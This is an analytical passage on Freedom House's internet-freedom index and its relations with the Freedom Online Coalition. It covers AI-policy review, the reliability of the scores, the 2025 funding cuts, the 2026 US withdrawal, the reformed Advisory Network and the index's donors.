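An example from Mexico in the 2026 edition shows why a member's AI policy would be hard to evaluate. The state of San Luis Potosí changed its penal code to ban the unauthorised use of AI to generate a person's image or voice, and the deliberate spread of AI-generated disinformation. The law exempts journalism. Vesteinsson writes that the authorities still used the law to arrest two online journalists in May 2026, apparently because they had reported on a video in which a local gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated.

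A reviewer who read only the law might have approved of it. Many governments want to stop people from using AI to impersonate others, and the Coalition called for safeguards against AI-driven disinformation in its 2025 statement. The abuse became visible only when officials enforced the law, so a review would need to cover both laws and activities, as Freedom House's 2024 wording does.

The Coalition's 2024 AI pledge would also have been of little use as a standard, because it concerns AI systems that governments buy and use, whereas the officials in San Luis Potosí were punishing people for what they published. The Coalition's general commitment to free expression fits the case better. But the Coalition's members are national governments, and Mexico's government could reply that a state had passed the law. A review would have to decide whether that is an adequate answer.

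### How far to trust the scores

The index's main weakness is that its scores look more exact than the judgements behind them. One of the six points Kenya lost is based on an investigation by the *Daily Nation* newspaper into the mobile provider Safaricom. Safaricom denied the report, demanded a retraction and threatened to sue. Another researcher might reasonably have waited for more evidence. A single point can also change a country's band, as it could have for Georgia in 2025.

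Some of the comparisons between countries also look odd. Armenia scored 72, two points below Germany and seven above South Korea. In Freedom in the World, Freedom House gave Armenia 54, South Korea 83 and Germany 95. These results do not contradict each other, because a country can have an open internet and weak democratic institutions. But a South Korean official told that South Korea's internet is less free than Armenia's would want to see the reasoning.

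Freedom House's methodology contains a partial reply. Its researchers follow established coding guidelines and consult outside experts. Freedom House also explains each point Kenya lost, so the Kenyan government can dispute a particular finding. It answers the objection that governments are blamed for what others do by saying that it rates the freedom people actually have, whoever restricts it.

That defends the index well as a description of life online, but less well as a way to judge governments. A six-point fall with documented causes, like Kenya's, is solid evidence that things got worse, even though staff took over the scoring that year. A fall of only a point or two may not be solid evidence of a decline.

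### How the findings reach governments

Freedom House launched the 2023 edition at that year's Internet Governance Forum. Other organisations also use the scores. APC's *Kenya UPR joint stakeholder report 2024* (2024), a submission to the UN's review of Kenya, cited the country's 2023 score of 66. In that review, other governments question Kenya about its record, which is close to what Freedom House wanted the Coalition to do.

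Coalition members have also used the index. In a joint statement to the UN Human Rights Council in March 2025, the Freedom Online Coalition's *Item 3* (2025), they reportedly cited the index's finding that internet freedom was declining worldwide. They also welcomed the Global Digital Compact's call to refrain from internet shutdowns, less than nine months after the shutdown in Kenya. Governments can quote a global trend without discussing their own scores, so citing the index shows that they find it useful but not that they accept its judgement of them.

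Freedom House has sometimes presented its scores to governments more directly. Before the Summit for Democracy, a US-led meeting in December 2021, Freedom House (2021) published a scorecard for each participating country, with the country's ratings and the areas where it thought the country underperformed. It urged each government to focus its commitments on those areas and planned to work with local groups to monitor what the government did over the following year. The Coalition could adopt a similar process with little added administration.

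All of this pressure is public. There is no documented case of Freedom House privately lobbying a member government over its score. The closest examples are published requests to the United States while it was still a member, such as the call in 2023 and 2024 for lawmakers to reform or repeal Section 702, a foreign surveillance law. Freedom House staff may well have raised Kenya's arrests or Germany's prosecutions with diplomats they met through the Advisory Network, but the scores are not evidence that they did.

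## Funding cuts, the US withdrawal and the new Advisory Network

When the Coalition published its 2024 AI statement, Freedom House held a seat on the Advisory Network and published an index covering more than 70 countries. Within two years, Freedom House had lost most of its US government funding and no longer employed the person who had held the seat. The United States had also left the Coalition.

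### The cuts of 2025

On 20 January 2025, a US executive order froze all programmes funded by American foreign aid. Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (2025) quotes Freedom House's announcement that the freeze ended more than 80 percent of its programmes and activities, which had spanned over 140 countries, and that the organisation laid off "a large portion of its staff".

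Freedom on the Net lost its own grant on 4 March. Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2025) say that the State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor had supported the index for several years. The 2025 edition still had almost three months of events to cover, so Freedom House turned to other donors to finish it. It thanked six former employees as "instrumental to the research process". Some may have lost their jobs in the cuts, but Freedom House did not say why they left.

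Freedom House also lost funding for emergency support to human rights defenders. Hendrix and Jahangir add that the cuts made it harder to sustain a network of more than 200 internet freedom defenders. That probably made Freedom House a weaker adviser too, since local contacts can tell it how a law works in practice.

Allie Funk left the same year, after at least much of the work on the 2025 edition was done. Freedom House gives no reason for her departure, and it is unclear whether the cuts contributed.

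Freedom House kept some staff for this work. *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Jennifer Brody, deputy director of policy and advocacy for technology and democracy, presented the 2026 edition's recommendations at its launch. She had held the same post a year earlier. Freedom House can therefore still lobby governments on AI, whether or not it has a seat on the Network.

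### A smaller index

The 72 countries in the 2025 edition had 89 percent of the world's internet users, according to Freedom House (2025). The 38 in the 2026 edition have about 71 percent, Vesteinsson said at the launch moderated by Hendrix. Freedom House dropped nearly half the countries but a much smaller share of the users, because it kept very large countries such as China. This selection suits a report on global trends better than an assessment of the Coalition, because many of its members are small countries.

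The 2026 edition scores at least two Coalition members, Estonia and Georgia, whose results Vesteinsson reports. Freedom House probably also scored Australia, Mexico and the United Kingdom, where Vesteinsson discusses new measures. The edition scores at most 21 members, the number of current members in the 2025 edition, because Freedom House added no new countries. If Freedom House cut members and non-members at the same rate, about eleven members would remain. Iceland was probably cut, since it outscored Estonia in 2025 but Vesteinsson names Estonia as the freest country in 2026.

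Fewer outsiders now contribute to the scores than when every country had its own outside author, so a government can more easily dismiss a score it dislikes as the opinion of a few people in Washington. For the 2025 edition, Freedom House lists nineteen outside contributors, counting each organisation or pair of colleagues once, plus anonymous experts from Bangladesh, Georgia, Kyrgyzstan and Russia. Some of them may have advised on several countries. Hendrix and Jahangir report that in 2026 Freedom House again relied on summaries by its own staff and consulted experts on only some of them.

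### The United States leaves the Coalition

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, conventions and treaties, including the Coalition. Konstantinos Komaitis, a fellow at DFRLab who sits on the Advisory Network, argued the next day in *Trump Ends America's Leadership on Internet Freedom* (2026) that leaving the Coalition mattered far more than its obscure place on the list, among climate and development bodies, suggested.

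US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the organisations had become "dominated by progressive ideology and detached from national interests", according to TechRadar's *Americans should be concerned*. He was referring to dozens of bodies, including the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, so his remark is poor evidence that the US left because of the Coalition's work on AI or any other particular position.

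The United States gave formal notice in a letter to Switzerland, the Coalition's chair, on 10 February. The Freedom Online Coalition (2026) issued a statement regretting the withdrawal and saying it "remains open to re-engagement". Media Rights Agenda's *United States Formally Withdraws from Freedom Online Coalition* (2026) dates the statement to 12 February. The statement did not criticise the American government. Switzerland also sent an official reply.

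Freedom House's essay on the 2026 edition includes a note on the United States that does not mention the withdrawal. This is unsurprising, since the index measures conditions inside a country. It is unclear whether Freedom House commented on the withdrawal elsewhere.

The US score stayed at 73 in 2026, four points above the Partly Free range, after falling three points the year before. Vesteinsson describes extensive federal surveillance of activists who organised online against immigration agents in Minnesota, and prosecutions of online journalists who covered the protests. In Tennessee, police jailed a man for 37 days over a Facebook meme about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

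Now that the United States has left the Coalition, Freedom House can no longer measure this conduct against promises the government made to its partners as a member, including the 2024 pledge on AI. The chair can no longer call for a review, and advisers can no longer use the Coalition's meetings to question American diplomats in front of other governments or ask them to support a proposal.

The regular evaluations that Freedom House wanted may not have achieved much in practice. The United States had already stayed off the 2025 AI statement, and a government willing to leave 66 bodies and agreements at once would probably not have changed its policing to avoid a bad review. Evaluations would have put the American record before the other members, but they could not have kept the country in the Coalition. Freedom House can still publish the country's score and lobby Congress.

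Freedom House's larger loss may be the United States as a sponsor. Blinken had announced the 2024 statement himself, and Freedom House, based in Washington, could reach the State Department more easily than it could reach most foreign ministries. It would now need the Advisory Network or another member government to bring its proposals to the Coalition's governments. The Netherlands and Germany, which co-chaired the AI task force in 2025, would be obvious choices.

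### The new Advisory Network

The Coalition was also changing how it picked its advisers. *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #2 2026* (2026) describes a review of the Advisory Network's terms of reference as "a condition to accepting the results of the previous selection". Sitting members had picked the new ones in that selection, and the minutes do not identify what was wrong with it. Judging by the new rules, the governments wanted more turnover and more control over the outcome.

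A review committee first met on 12 February 2026. The Freedom Online Coalition (2026) then invited applications until 10 May for a cohort to serve from 2026 to 2028. Under the new procedure, every sitting member had to reapply. Each member's expiring term counted as the first of the two allowed, so even long-serving members could seek another two years.

Two of the rules particularly affect groups like Freedom House. Seats are not transferable, so an organisation cannot give a departed employee's seat to a colleague. An organisation also normally counts towards the region where it is headquartered. An American one would presumably fall under "Western Europe and Others", which should hold no more than 40 percent of the seats, and the selectors try to avoid too many members from one country. The cap on each stakeholder group leaves civil society about twelve of the 30 seats. American campaign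 groups therefore compete with one another for seats, and to some extent with American companies.

Media Rights Agenda (2026), whose director, Edetaen Ojo, is one of the new members, gives the fullest account of the result. It reports a cohort of 30 people and names 29, none of whom it identifies with Freedom House. It lists one of the 29, Sarah Clarke, without an employer, and two organisations, International IDEA and IFEX, without matching them to a named person. Clarke and the unnamed thirtieth member could represent those two organisations, in which case Freedom House would have no one in the cohort.

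So Freedom House probably has no seat, but this is an inference from another organisation's announcement, not from the Coalition's official list. It is also unknown whether Freedom House applied.

Even if Freedom House's absence were confirmed, it would be little evidence of what the governments think of the organisation. Media Rights Agenda describes Ojo as one of only "a few members" to be reappointed, so many other organisations must have lost or given up their places. The new cohort does include representatives of ICNL, which helped lead the drafting of the 2025 AI statement, and of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Cloudflare.

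Freedom House also has contacts among the new members. Mahsa Alimardani, an Iran specialist at the human rights group Witness, spoke on the panel at Freedom House's 2026 launch and sits on the new Network. The Global Network Initiative has kept its seat, so Freedom House could still pass ideas to the governments through these members.

### Who pays for the index

Hendrix and Jahangir report that Freedom on the Net relied substantially on US government money for years. They also report that funders of the 2026 edition include the Dutch foreign ministry, Google and the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access and open standards. A comparison of the 2025 list with the one in Freedom House's *FOTN 2018 Acknowledgements* (2018) shows that these donors are not new.

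| Funder | 2018 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| US State Department | Yes | Until 4 March 2025 |
| Dutch foreign ministry | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes |
| Internet Society | Yes | Yes |
| New York Community Trust | Yes | Yes |
| Oath, then the owner of Yahoo and AOL | Yes | No |
| Dutch Postcode Lottery | No | Yes |
| Internet Society Foundation | No | Yes |
| Proton, a Swiss email and VPN company | No | Yes |

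Freedom House does not give amounts in either list, so readers cannot tell how large the American share was or who now pays the most. But the remaining donors must matter more to the project now that the State Department no longer pays.

The Dutch ministry is the most awkward of these funders because Freedom House scores the Netherlands, one of the Coalition's most active members, and has asked the Coalition to evaluate its members too. Google is in a similar position. It helps pay for the index, which takes account of what technology companies do, and its head of human rights, Alexandria Walden, advises the governments through the Network.

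Proton sells a VPN, so it has a commercial interest in Freedom House's work. Freedom House lowers a country's score for blocking VPNs, which hide a user's traffic and help people get around censorship. At the 2026 launch, where a Proton manager was on the panel, Brody opposed laws that would make VPN providers log what their users do. Still, most digital rights groups would take the same position without a VPN company's money.

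Freedom House's main safeguard is a declaration that donors "have no influence over the content" of its publications. It also names its donors and uses only private American donations to fund its work on the United States. This funding rule addressed the most obvious conflict of interest in earlier years, when the State Department funded an index that scored the United States. Freedom House describes no equivalent rule for the Netherlands.

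Some evidence suggests that donors do not dictate Freedom House's positions. In 2023, when Google was already a longtime funder, it called for mandatory independent audits of AI systems. That year it also urged Congress to reform or repeal an American surveillance law. The Netherlands' score rose in 2025, but so did those of Chile and Costa Rica, and nothing suggests that Dutch money affected the Dutch score.

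Freedom House attributes the three-point fall in the American score to restrictions on civic space. The fall appeared in the edition that coincided with the United States cancelling its grant, so a sceptic could also suspect retaliation. But Freedom House left the score unchanged in 2026, when it could easily have lowered it again.

Influence over the choice of subjects or countries would be harder to detect than pressure on a score. The change in method makes both harder to rule out, because fewer people outside Freedom House now see the draft scores and could notice something odd.

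Freedom House could avoid government money altogether, but giving up the Dutch ministry's grant could leave Freedom on the Net more dependent on the technology industry. The donors listed in the *Acknowledgements* (2026) for Freedom in the World, Freedom House's broader index, are foundations, individuals, a Dutch charity lottery and two companies, Google and Meta. Both companies have seats on the new Advisory Network.
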